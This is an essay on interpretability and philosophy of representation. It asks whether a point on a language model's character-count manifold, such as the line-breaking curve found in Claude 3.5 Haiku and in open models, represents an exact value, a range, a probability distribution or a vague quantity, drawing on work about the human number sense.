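# Imprecision and vagueness in what points on neural manifolds represent

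## Feature manifolds, content and four kinds of inexactness

Neural networks often encode a quantity, such as a date, a hue or the length of a line of text, as a position along a curve in activation space, the space whose points are the network's possible internal states at one stage of its computation. Researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a feature manifold. They can read the quantity back from a point on the curve, but only roughly, so what a single point represents is open to dispute. It might represent one exact value, a range of values, a probability distribution over values, or something with no sharp limits. Philosophers have argued over the same options for human perception and the human sense of number, and since 2025 researchers have had detailed measurements of language models to compare with their arguments.

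### A count of characters

A recurring example from here on is how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Source code, old emails and court rulings often wrap at a set number of characters, and a model that continues such a text has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. The model receives only a sequence of integers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the integers do not show how many characters a token has. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last break, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract to find the space left, and compare that with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum",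 needs ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the right prediction is a line break.

At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of n numbers called an activation vector, which is a point in n-dimensional space. Later layers use only these points. Gurnee's team stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, they averaged the vectors after layer 2, which gave 150 average points. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points spreads most, showed that six directions capture 95% of the variance among the averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the points form one twisting curve, in order of count. In the first three directions, the curve resembles a helix.

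Representing a count along a straight line limits both resolution and computation. If 150 counts lie on a ray, with equal steps between neighbours that are large enough to stand out from the noise, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Language models of this kind also keep rescaling their vectors to a standard length. Rescaling preserves only direction, and the directions of points on a single line span at most 180 degrees. The linear operations that carry information between layers can stretch or shift a line, but they can also rotate a curve, and the model uses a rotation to compare the current count with the text's line width.

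At the other extreme, the model could give each count a separate direction. That would separate the counts perfectly, but it would use many dimensions of a vector that also has to carry everything else the model needs at that token. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a small error in the estimate would look the same as a large one. The curve is a compromise that keeps nearby counts close together and distant counts apart. Fitting it into six dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing: the similarity between the vector for 42 and the vectors for other counts falls with distance, drops below zero, and then rises again. They reproduced these ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest.

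Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of ten million learned directions, called features, each active on only some inputs. Ten of these features track the character count. One is active when the line holds roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, so for most counts two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The ranges widen as the count rises. The researchers also used probes, which are small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes that had to pick one of the 150 possible counts had a root mean squared error of 5 characters (roughly, the typical size of a miss). Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign of some intrinsic noise in the representation.

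A simpler linear probe on the same model accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the count, which is consistent with a typical error of 5. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, their standard deviation is about 43, so an error of 5 leaves a little over 1% of the variation unexplained. The model can therefore distinguish a short line from a long one very well, but it distinguishes 42 from 44 poorly.

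### The curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have looked for the curve in models with public weights. In the T-Tech study *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and ran linear probes on every layer of several models. The results below are for the layer where the probe did best.

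| Model | Best layer | Variation in the count that the probe explains | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 72% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 49% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |

Most of these models clearly have the curve and features with hill-shaped responses that peak at particular counts, but GPT-2 is the exception. Models in the GPT-2 family also get only 12% to 20% of line breaks right, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data explains the gap. Size does not, since the largest GPT-2 is bigger than Pythia-410m.

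The open models represent the count much less exactly than Haiku does. With counts spread evenly up to 150, a probe that explains 79% of the variation has a typical error of about 20 characters. Some of that error may come from the probe, because a linear probe fits a curved arrangement imperfectly, but the probe that did so well on Haiku was also linear.

In the Gemma-3-4B row, the averages lie almost wholly in three dimensions, yet a probe recovers only half of the variation in the count. Averaging removes scatter, so the averages can form a tidy curve even when individual vectors are hard to read. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. Three directions held 96.8% of the variance of the averages, but an ideal helix accounted for only 69% of the variance once they included every individual token. Their probe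 did slightly better than the earlier one on this model (86%, again at layer 5). Deleting the three directions made line breaks much worse, while deleting three random directions had little effect. The curve therefore summarises many vectors, and at any one token the network has a single point somewhere near it.

The geometry also appears in some other tasks, but not all. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found it in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where it tracks how much of a sentence or a string of DNA letters remains before a target length. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares how three models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and numeric magnitude. One-dimensional curves appeared where the model could compute the quantity from the identity of nearby tokens. Tasks that required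 the model to combine information across positions, or to extract meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent arrangements. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies a small network trained only to break lines. The curve formed as the network began to break lines accurately, and deleting the subspace before that point did no harm. So the curve is a common solution to one sort of problem, and the models use it in line breaking, at least.

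### Four summaries of one estimate

Gurnee and colleagues give four ways to summarise the model's estimate of the count from a single activation vector, x. They present the four as complementary perspectives on one object, which seems right for explaining how the computation works. But the four summaries are different answers to the question of what x represents.

The first summary is the set of activities of the ten features. How fine-grained its content is depends on whether one reads the features one at a time or jointly. A feature that is active from 35 to 55 seems to mean "between 35 and 55" when read alone. If a second, overlapping feature is also active, the two together suggest a narrower range, and the ratio of their strengths can narrow it further.

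The second is the projection of x into the six-dimensional subspace, the six coordinates of x that are relevant to the count. The team claims only that two inputs have similar counts if their projections are close, and gives no number. A projection can also fall well off the curve, at a point that isn't the average for any count.

The third is the point on the curve nearest to the projection. This does give a single number, and the length of the projection serves as a measure of confidence, so a long vector near 42 would represent 42 with more confidence than a short one in the same direction. The number may still need rounding, because the nearest point can lie between the averages for 42 and 43, and no line has 42.4 characters.

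The last summary applies the 150 probes and turns their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If wᵢ is the probe for count i, the probability of i given the vector x is exp(wᵢ·x) divided by the sum of exp(wⱼ·x) over all 150 probes. If the resulting distribution over counts is bell-shaped around 42 with a standard deviation of 5, then 42 itself gets a probability of about 8%, and the counts from 37 to 47 together get about 73%. The nearest-point summary of the same vector would give only 42.

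The softmax summary cannot by itself show that the model represents probabilities. Softmax turns any vector into positive numbers that add up to one, and researchers trained the probes, so the readout method gives the result the form of a distribution. The same caution applies to the third summary, which returns a single value because it selects the nearest point.

The length of the vector is a more promising clue, because it is a property of the network. The third and fourth summaries partly agree about it. When x is halved, the nearest point typically stays near the same count, while the softmax distribution flattens. If 42 was nine times as probable as 50, it is now three times as probable. But *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a different interpretation of length. It sets out a formal theory in which each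 feature contributes a vector of length one multiplied by a non-negative number. The vector's direction represents the feature's value (which hue, which year), and the multiplier represents the degree to which the feature is present in the input. On this theory, a short vector means that the character count is barely present at that token, not necessarily that the count is uncertain.

Some evidence on length comes from the days of the week, whose average vectors form a ring in several models. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied the balance between the two days. As the balance became more even, the vectors moved toward the centre of the ring, ending up 21% to 27% closer to it than with sentences fully committed to one day. They hardly moved around the ring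 toward the other day. This fits length as confidence, but it also fits length as presence, because a sentence split between two days arguably has less of either. The doubt in these sentences is also explicit in the text, whereas doubt about a character count would have to arise from the model's own rough counting. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its count.

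### Vehicle, content and correctness

Part of the difficulty is that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network and for something in the world that the network responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the standard philosophical remedy of separating the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing. In the running case, it is the activation vector at the token where the line has reached 42 characters. The content is how the vehicle represents the world as being, for example that the line holds 42 characters.

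A content has a correctness condition, which is how the world must be for the representation to be correct. This is the most useful of the three notions here, because it turns a vague disagreement about "what the point means" into a disagreement about cases. Suppose the line holds 44 characters, and the vector lies nearest to the average for 42. With the vehicle held fixed, the representation is incorrect if its content is "exactly 42" but correct if its content is "between 37 and 47". If the content is a distribution that gives 44 a probability of 7%, neither "correct" nor "incorrect" seems quite right, and a score for how well the distribution did might serve better.

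What fixes a vehicle's content is disputed. Williams and colleagues list the main candidates: the vehicle's relation to the inputs that cause it, its relation to the behaviour it produces, the training examples, and its relations to other vehicles. Several of these involve the representation's consumer, a later part of the same network that takes the vehicle as input and acts on it. A probe stands outside the network, so it is not a consumer. It may extract information that no later layer uses, or miss information that one does.

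### Analog representation

A curve with an ordered series of counts along it looks like an analog representation, and philosophers have made definite claims about how exact analog representations are. The usual first example is a mercury thermometer, which represents a higher temperature by a taller column, so that one magnitude mirrors another. A digital thermometer represents the same temperatures with numerals, and the numeral for a higher temperature is not generally bigger. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin, 2022) traces this mirroring idea to David Lewis's 1971 work and to several later philosophers, including Corey Maley.

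Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, gives the idea a precise form. A representation is an analog representation of a quantity Q, with resolution r, under three conditions:

- The representation has some property P whose amount specifies the amount of Q.
- P is a monotonic function of Q that preserves order, so that P never falls as Q rises.
- Any change in P reflects a change in Q, while a change in Q shows up in P only if it is larger than r.

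These conditions don't require P to vary smoothly. If the second hand of a watch ticks once a second, it is still an analog representation of time, because its angle grows as time passes. Maley also describes a thermometer whose column moves only in one-centimetre steps, one for each degree from 0 to 100. The column has 101 possible heights for infinitely many temperatures, so many temperatures share each height, but the thermometer is still analog.

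The character count fits the definition fairly well, provided that the property mirroring the count is distance along the curve. The curve bends back on itself, so straight-line distance through activation space does not mirror the count, and some individual coordinates rise and fall as the count increases. Researchers obtain the distance along the curve by following it, and it takes further evidence to show that the network computes with that distance.

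An analog representation can be discrete, which matters here because researchers draw the curve through a finite set of averages and interpolate between them. Character counts are whole numbers, so a point halfway between 42 and 43 need not represent anything. Gupta and colleagues moved a vector steadily around the weekday ring at layer 2 and found that behaviour barely changed near each day but changed abruptly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother response. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports smooth and predictable changes in output when researchers move vectors along the manifolds for colour and temperature. Colour and temperature are continuous and weekdays are not, which may account for some of the difference. How close to the output researchers intervene may account for more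 of it.

Lee and colleagues disagree with the mirroring theorists about what makes a system analog. Lee and colleagues argue that every representational system has vehicles, contents and an interpretation function that maps vehicles to contents, and that whether the system is analog depends on the rule this function follows. They imagine two maps that use the same 100 shades of red for the same 100 population densities. In one, somebody assigned the shades to the densities one at a time. In the other, the rule is that darker means denser. The pairings are identical, but only the second map is analog. If they are right, the shape of a curve cannot by itself determine what its points represent, since the same shape could go with different rules.

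The stepped thermometer shows why this matters for exactness. Suppose the column stands at 23 cm whenever the temperature is at least 23 degrees and below 24. That height could represent 23 degrees or the whole interval. Maley's conditions run from temperature to height, and they hold either way. An interpretation function runs from height to content, so defining one requires choosing between the two. The choice hardly matters for a household thermometer, but it matters a good deal for a count that a probe can recover only to within about 5 characters.

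### Noise, imprecision, vagueness and uncertainty

"Inexact" covers at least four different conditions, and a bathroom scale can have any of them. Take a person who weighs 70.3 kg.

One scale shows 70.1, then 70.6, then 70.2, all within a minute. The weight has stayed the same and the display has changed. This is noise: variation in the vehicle when the represented quantity stays the same. It is a fact about displays, and it leaves open what any one display means. (A language model with fixed weights gives the same vector every time it processes the same text, so what counts as noise there needs some care. For the character count, the relevant variation is between different texts whose lines happen to be equally long.)

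Another scale shows only whole kilograms, and it shows 70 every time, without noise. If "70" means "70 to the nearest kilogram", its content is imprecise, or coarse, because any weight from 69.5 up to 70.5 kg would make the display correct. Philosophers call a general property a determinable and a more specific way of having it a determinate. Scarlet is a determinate of red. Weighing 70.3 kg is a determinate of weighing between 69.5 and 70.5 kg, just as a count of 42 is a determinate of a count between 40 and 50. An imprecise content can still have sharp boundaries, since the display would be wrong for a weight of 70.51 kg.

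Suppose someone glances at an old dial scale and says "about seventy". The remark is correct if the weight is 70.3 kg and incorrect if it is 85 kg, but there is no exact weight at which it stops being correct. A representation is vague when no sharp line separates the values that would make it correct from those that would not. A better scale would not help find the line, because the vagueness doesn't come from ignorance of the weight.

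A more elaborate scale might take several noisy readings and print a 60% chance of 70 kg, a 25% chance of 71 and a 15% chance of 69. This is uncertainty, a weighting of possible values by how likely each is. More readings would shift the weights and usually concentrate them. Each value here is a definite number of kilograms, so a representation can be uncertain among precise values. It can also be certain of an imprecise one, as when the scale prints a 100% chance of "between 69.5 and 70.5".

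These kinds of inexactness are easy to confuse, and the most important confusion for what follows is mistaking noise for imprecision. The probes' error of 5 characters measures scatter in the vehicles plus whatever the probes miss. It does not follow that each vector has the content "42, give or take 5". The scale that jitters between 70.1 and 70.6 may represent one exact weight on each occasion and be wrong most of the time. Inferring coarse content from scatter requires a further premise about what determines content, and the views below differ over that premise.

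### Weber's law and scalar variability

The human and animal sense of number becomes less exact as numbers get larger. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference between two magnitudes that an observer can reliably detect is a fixed proportion of their size. An observer who can just tell 10 dots from 12 can just tell 50 from 60, but can't reliably tell 50 from 52. Estimates show a matching pattern called scalar variability, in which the spread of repeated estimates grows in proportion to the magnitude. If the spread is 2 at a magnitude of 10, it is 10 at a magnitude of 50.

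Gurnee and colleagues liken the widening ranges of the ten features to the way biological brains represent number. The two are similar, but Weber's law requires more than widening: the ranges must widen in strict proportion to the count. The error of 5 characters can't show whether they do, because it pools all the counts. If the spread were proportional and every count from 1 to 150 were equally common, a pooled error of 5 would correspond to a spread of about 0.06n at a count of n, which is 0.6 characters at a count of 10 and nearly 9 at 150. A constant spread of 5 would give the same pooled error.

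Other studies find that higher counts are represented closer together. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), neighbouring counts from 91 to 100 are less than half as far apart as those from 1 to 10. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, found neighbouring high counts three to six times closer together than low ones, in two models of around 30 billion parameters that often miscount large totals. Whether this crowding amounts to Weber's law depends on how steep it is. On a purely logarithmic scale, one standard way to produce the law, the gaps between 91 and 100 would average about a twenty-fourth of those between 1 and 10. Spans of time seem to follow a logarithmic pattern. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) reports that, in language models, the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years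 are roughly equal in length. Even a perfect fit to Weber's law would describe only how the vehicles vary and how well an observer can tell them apart, so it would be compatible with each of the following views about content.

### The four views

Suppose again that the activation vector lies nearest to the average for a count of 42.

- The exact-value view holds that the point represents the line as having exactly 42 characters, and that the scatter around the curve makes many such representations slightly wrong.
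- The range view holds that the point represents the count as lying somewhere in an interval, say from 37 to 47, and that it does not single out any count within the interval.
- The probability view holds that the point represents a distribution, which gives 42 more weight than 44 and gives 44 much more weight than 60.
- The vagueness view holds that the point represents a count of about 42, and that nothing in the network or its surroundings draws a sharp line between the counts that would make this correct and the counts that would not.

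## The view that a point stands for one exact value

On the exact-value view, the network's accuracy has limits, but the content of each activation vector is as sharp as a numeral.

A system that often confuses 42 with 44 could still represent each value exactly, because noise in the vehicles that carry exact contents would produce the same confusions. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, imagines that the brain represents the length of a line by the firing rate of some neurons. A 40-inch line usually produces 40 spikes a second, sometimes 39 or 41, and less often 38 or 42. An observer with such a brain would often misjudge which of two lines is longer when they are 39 and 40 inches, but almost never when they are 20 and 40. If the brain instead used binary digits, and noise flipped digits at random, the errors would not cluster around the true length. The code for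 40 is 101000. One flip can turn it into 100000, which is 32, while reaching 39 (100111) takes four flips. Beck concludes that the vehicles of magnitude perception are analog. Beck's own account of their content is coarser than the exact-value view, but the firing-rate model works just as well if each rate stands for one exact length, so confusion between neighbouring values is evidence about the vehicles and does not settle how precise their content is.

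### Halberda's argument

Psychologists call the rough sense of number that humans share with many animals the approximate number system. In the standard model, seeing eight dots produces a bell-shaped bump of neural activity centred near 8 on an ordered scale, the "mental number line". The bump for 16 is twice as wide as the bump for 8, and a single quantity, the Weber fraction, sets how fast the width grows. Researchers often take the width to show that the represented number is itself fuzzy. Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, argues that it shows no such thing. The argument uses position in space as its example, and runs roughly as follows:

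1. The bump for a quantity has a centre and a width, and the width can change while the centre stays where it is.
2. As the bump for a person's position widens, the person becomes less sure where they are.
3. The person still takes themselves to be in exactly one place.
4. If the width were part of the represented value, the person would represent their position as spread out.
5. So the centre gives the value, which is exact, and the width gives only the degree of confidence in it.

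Halberda supports the claim that width and centre can vary independently by pointing out that fog makes people less certain of a distance without changing their estimate of it. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Endogenous precision of the number sense*. They had people estimate and compare numbers drawn from narrower or wider ranges. The spread of the responses grew less than proportionally with the width of the range, and it grew differently in the two tasks, so the spread doesn't depend on the number alone. They explain this as a trade-off between the expected reward and the resources that precise encoding requires. This explanation is separate from the claim that the spread signals confidence.

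The second and third premises rest on a thought experiment. Someone stands 9 to 15 feet from a wall, closes their eyes and walks slowly towards it. They grow less and less sure how far they have gone, but they still expect to hit the wall at one moment, even though they don't know when, rather than sink into it by degrees. Halberda calls this a prediction, since nobody had run this exact experiment systematically. The claim about widening bumps has some support from rats, whose position-coding cells produce wider bumps when the animals run through a familiar arena in the dark.

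If the prediction is right, it rules out a content on which the walker's body is spread over several feet of floor. But the content could still be "in exactly one place, somewhere between four and seven feet from the wall", which leaves open which place that is. Halberda sometimes describes the bump in nearly these terms, as marking the likely positions, one of which is the true one. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that a quantity is represented as having one exact value, but not the claim that the representation specifies which value.

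The same gap affects Halberda's argument from learning. Halberda suggests that if children's number contents were fuzzy, children would have no right answer to look for when they see a crowd of dots. A child who takes the crowd to have one exact number, but feels unsure which, has a reason to find a better method, such as counting, and so does a child who represents the number as "one of those between 20 and 30".

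### What comparisons of close numbers show

Some of Halberda's opponents go further than saying that number contents are coarse. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey wrote in 2009 that people do not experience the difference between eight and nine at all, because they cannot tell them apart without counting. Halberda answers with data from more than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85, who judged which of two briefly flashed groups of dots was larger, at ratios from 2 to 1 (such as 20 dots against 10) down to 8 to 7. Accuracy declined smoothly as the ratio got harder and did not fall to chance. In a 1965 experiment by Rilling and McDiarmid, a pigeon was still right about 70% of the time at 45 against 50.

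The standard model predicts this pattern. If estimates of a number n are normally distributed with a spread of wn, where w is the Weber fraction, the probability of correctly picking the larger of n₁ and n₂ is

Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w √(n₁² + n₂²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is above one half whenever the two numbers differ. Beck quotes Halberda and a colleague, Darko Odic, on an extreme case: in theory, even a baby would do better than chance at telling 10,001 dots from 10,000. With a Weber fraction of 0.1, the formula gives a success rate of 50.03%, and an experimenter would need something like 25 million trials to detect the advantage.

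No one has run that experiment. The hardest ratio in the large study was 8 to 7, so the claim about neighbouring large numbers depends on extending the curve. Halberda adds that studies with harder ratios have rarely found a drop to chance. In one exception, children faced many very hard trials, and Halberda thinks they became discouraged and gave up. That would be a failure of performance, not a limit on what they could represent. Similarly, a person who can't tell a sleeping cow from a boulder on a foggy night can still think clearly about cows.

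These results count heavily against Carey's claim, but they less clearly show that any single state has exact content. Consider again a bathroom scale that displays only whole kilograms, and suppose vibration shifts each weight reading by a random amount before rounding, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. Someone who weighs 70.3 kg will see 71 or more on about 34% of readings, and someone who weighs 70.4 kg will see it on about 42%. With enough readings, we could tell who is heavier. Yet a display of 71 still means only "71 to the nearest kilogram". Even a device with two outputs, "heavy" and "light", could separate the two people this way. Above-chance performance therefore shows that the exact quantity affects how often each state occurs, but not that any state has exact content.

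Halberda replies that the states are well ordered. Each estimate divides the numbers into those below it and those above it, with no third group. If contents were fuzzy, an animal might be able to represent that 9 is greater than 5 but not that 9 is greater than 8. The smooth curves suggest that the order has no such gaps.

The order may well be complete, but ranges can be completely ordered too. The range from 38 to 48 is higher than the range from 37 to 47 at both ends, and a series of ranges that each start and end one higher than the last is as completely ordered as the whole numbers. So the ordering supports the claim that different states have different contents, but it isn't evidence for or against each content being a single number.

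### Perceiving more finely than one can recognise

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke defends exact contents in a different way, by separating what people perceive from what they can recognise. As Beck explains the view, anyone can recognise three vertical strokes at a glance, but not 29, because they would have to count to notice if someone swapped in 28. Peacocke's recognisability condition classifies a perceptual content as digital if the perceiver can recognise what it represents by perception alone, and as analog if they can't.

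The case for exactness is that perception can be more specific than recognition. Peacocke holds that people perceive magnitudes themselves, and that magnitudes can differ by less than people can notice. Someone looking at a 40-inch line therefore perceives that exact length, even if they could not later tell it apart from a 40.1-inch line.

Beck objects that recognition comes in degrees, so any cut-off would be arbitrary. In Beck's amended version, content is analog where recognition gets gradually harder, as it does from seven strokes to eight to nine. Content is digital where the difficulty stays the same, as it does from one stroke to three, or changes abruptly, as it does at the boundary between the sounds "da" and "ta". This version describes the psychology better, but it no longer supports exact contents, since a gradual loss of recognition could equally come from contents that get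 gradually coarser.

"Perceives that very length" is also ambiguous. A blurred photograph can be of one particular face without showing it in full detail. Similarly, a person might perceive a line that is exactly 40 inches long without perceiving it as exactly 40 inches long. Peacocke's earlier work used a set of possible scenes to capture limited acuity. Peacocke establishes that poor recognition is compatible with exact content, but a reason to accept exact content has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the brain stores numbers.

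Gallistel (2021), in *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision*, proposes such a storage format. On this proposal, brains, including those of insects, represent rational numbers with a significand and an exponent, which together convey both a magnitude and its precision. In decimal notation with a two-digit significand, for example, 42 × 10⁰ is 42 and 42 × 10¹ is 420. The smallest possible change to the significand changes the first number by 1 and the second by 10, so the exponent indicates how finely the number is specified. This would give Halberda's distinction between value and confidence a physical basis, with a separate part of the vehicle for each.

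But Gallistel's format doesn't settle whether a number stands for an exact value or a range. A scientist who writes 4.2 × 10² usually means "420 to the nearest ten", which is a range. If brains use this format, the exponent might show how far to trust an exact value, or it might set the width of a range.

The second part may not concern precision. In *Observers Efficiently Extract the Minimal and Maximal Element in Perceptual Magnitude Sets*, Odic, Knowlton and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments in which undergraduates searched sets of items for the one with a given rank. They found the smallest and the largest faster and more accurately than any in between, even when there were more items than visual short-term memory can hold. Odic and colleagues conclude that the mind stores each magnitude relative to the range of the current input, which gives the two ends a special status. Such a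 state might record "28% of the way up", which would give an exact value only when combined with the ends of the range.

### Exact contents on the curve

For a network, the exact-value view needs a rule that assigns one count to each activation vector, and the nearest-point summary supplies one. Let γ(t) be the point on the curve for count t, and let π(x) be the projection of the vector x into the six-dimensional subspace. The content of x is then the t that minimizes the distance between π(x) and γ(t). If t can only be a whole number from 1 to 150, the rule divides the subspace into 150 cells, and all vectors that project into the same cell have the same content. When a line of 42 characters produces a vector that projects into the cell for 44, the model misrepresents the line as having 44 characters, and such mistakes would be very common.

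The exact-value view fits Gurnee and colleagues' description of the model's counting as an estimate that gets more accurate from one layer to the next. The combined output of five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the first layer accounts for 93% of the variation in the count, and that of eleven heads in the first two layers accounts for 97%. If all counts up to 150 are equally common, the typical error falls from about 11 characters to between 7 and 8. On this view, the second layer brings the estimate closer to the true count. The task also seems to call for exact counts. In the prompt about aluminum, the next word fits if the line has reached 40 characters, but not if it has reached 41.

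Halberda's account of confidence is harder to apply to activation vectors. In the standard model of the number sense, each occasion produces a bump with its own width. An activation vector is a single point, so it has no width. The scatter around 42 appears only when researchers compare vectors from many texts, while the later layers have only the vector for the current line. Halberda considers a similar model of the brain, in which each occasion produces one sharp mark on the number line and bumps appear only in averages, and holds that the argument applies to it equally well. The part about exact values might apply, but the claim that the spread signals confidence can't, unless some property of the single state varies with the spread. In Haiku, the obvious candidate is the length of the projected vector, but this may instead reflect how strongly the count is present.

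### Why 42, and not 42.3 or 43?

If nothing in the system responds to the difference between 42 and 42.3, it is hard to see what could make a point stand for one rather than the other. The nearest-point rule doesn't solve this by itself, because it assigns 42.3 to some vectors if t can be any number along the interpolated curve.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about the parallel question of which values the number sense can represent. Gallistel proposes that brains represent rational numbers, which include 42.3. Lyons (2021), in *Contents of the approximate number system*, argues for natural numbers and the ratios among them, and holds that the contents themselves are approximate. Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021) argue that the system represents "pure magnitudes", a more general kind of quantity that is not specified as either whole numbers or continuous amounts. So even someone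 who thinks contents are exact still has to say which values are available. For character counts, one good reason to choose whole numbers is that every line the model has received had a whole number of characters. But that reason comes from the texts, and the network itself may have no state or operation that marks 42.3 as impossible.

Choosing between 42 and 43 is harder, because both are possible counts. Suppose every state labelled n really represents n + 1, and every state labelled as a line width of k really represents k + 1. The space left on the line is the width minus the count, so it is the same under both labellings, as is every decision to break a line. The order of the states is also the same. We therefore can't use the ordering or the later computation to rule out the alternative labelling.

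A defender of exact contents can reply that a state gets its content from a systematic mapping between the whole curve and the whole range of counts, so no part of the network needs to respond specially to 42 as opposed to 43. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents a particular temperature even when it falls between two marks and nobody can read it that finely, because one rule covers every height. The rule for character counts has to preserve more than order. It must assign zero to the state at a line break, and a five-character token should take the state for n to the state for n + 5. Only one labelling meets both conditions. The critic's labelling fails at the start of the line, where it gives a count of one before there are any characters.

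This reply would work well if Haiku added exactly, but it adds only approximately. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in its first layer multiply the number of tokens since the line break by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The second layer refines the result. The states therefore follow the rule for addition only roughly, and slightly different mappings fit them about equally well.

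One such mapping assigns to each vector the most probable count given that vector, instead of the count whose average vector is nearest. The two can differ because low counts are more common than high ones. In the texts that Gurnee's team prepared, every full line passes through the low counts, but only the widest lines get near 150. If each line width supplied the same amount of text and the scatter is about 5 characters, the most probable count near 42 is about half a character lower than the nearest one, so the two mappings assign different whole numbers to nearly half of the vectors in that region. A different mixture of texts would change the size of the shift. Both mappings are systematic and cover the whole curve.

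The defender could appeal to training to choose between them. Training penalises the model for breaking a line in the wrong place, and a difference of one character can make a break wrong. This sets an exact standard that doesn't depend on how finely the network can discriminate. That is probably the best answer to the question about 43, but the standard applies directly to line breaks and only indirectly to the count. If a state represented a range, narrowing that range would also lead to fewer bad breaks. To show that the state has an exact content, and not just that the output has an exact standard, the defender has to add that a state represents whatever count it would indicate if the mechanism worked without error.

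## The view that a point stands for a range of values

On the range view, a system's states represent values only as precisely as the system can tell them apart, so a vector near 42 that stands for 37 to 47 is correct for a line of 44 characters.

Noisy states can have exact contents, so scatter in the vehicles can't establish the range view. A better argument starts from the reason philosophers assign contents, which is to tell mental states apart. They do this with abstract objects, such as propositions or numbers, and have endless objects to choose from. Beck adopts the philosopher Richard Heck's principle that, other things being equal, the structure of the chosen objects should match that of the things they classify. Rational numbers suit temperatures, because between any two temperatures there is a third, while whole numbers suit the players on a basketball team. For perception, the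 objects should match the pattern in what perceivers can recognise and tell apart.

People confuse seven strokes with six more often than they confuse six with five. Exact numbers fit this pattern badly, because seven is as far from six as six is from five. Ranges that widen as the number grows fit it better, because the ranges for six and seven overlap more than those for five and six. A defender of exact contents can reply that the pattern is a feature of the vehicles and need not appear in the content. So the argument for ranges should persuade only someone who already thinks that contents should summarise abilities.

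### Sets of situations

Peacocke set out one version of the view in 1992. A scenario, in his sense, is a way of filling in the space around a perceiver. For each distance and direction, it specifies whether there is a surface there and, if so, its texture, hue, saturation and brightness. A scenario can be accurate or inaccurate only once someone assigns it to a place and a time, just as "I am happy" can be true or false only once someone says it.

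Peacocke adds that, strictly, the content of an experience is a set of scenarios, namely all the ways of filling in the space that would make the experience correct. Sharper vision means a smaller set. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, the set grows, because the experience would now be correct with the edge of a table in any of several slightly different places.

Beck extends this to number. The content of seeing seven strokes might be a set of scenarios with five, six, seven, eight or nine strokes. The experience is correct if any one of them is actual, and it doesn't favour seven over the others. For 27 strokes, the set might run from 20 to 34. Beck offers these figures as illustrations, but they follow Weber's law quite closely, since the first range extends 29% either side of its middle and the second 26%.

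A set of this kind seems to be a long disjunction, such as "five strokes, or six, or seven, and so on". *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception* (Du, 2025) adapts a principle from Adam Pautz that rules out experiences with such contents. For instance, nobody can have an experience whose content is that a surface is either pure blue or pure green, and it is hard to imagine what that would be like.

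Ranges of neighbouring values seem less strange than blue-or-green. Morrison (2016) points out in *Perceptual Confidence* that if a ball rolls to a stop somewhere between 6 and 10 metres away, people can perceive that range of distances without perceiving the ball as being at all of them at once. Du's principle also concerns how things can appear in conscious experience, so it has no obvious bearing on activation vectors. But it does reveal a gap in the set version. Any collection of situations forms a set, including one with five strokes and nine strokes but nothing in between, so the set version needs some explanation of why perception never has contents like that.

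### General properties

The second version has such a reason, because it starts from general properties that things can have, and "five or nine" isn't a natural candidate for one. Nanay, in *Perceiving Indeterminately*, describes someone who wakes in the dark and looks at a scarlet dress on a chair. As the room gets lighter, the dress looks reddish, then perhaps bright red, and finally scarlet. On Nanay's account, the person's perceptual state attributes increasingly specific colours to the dress.

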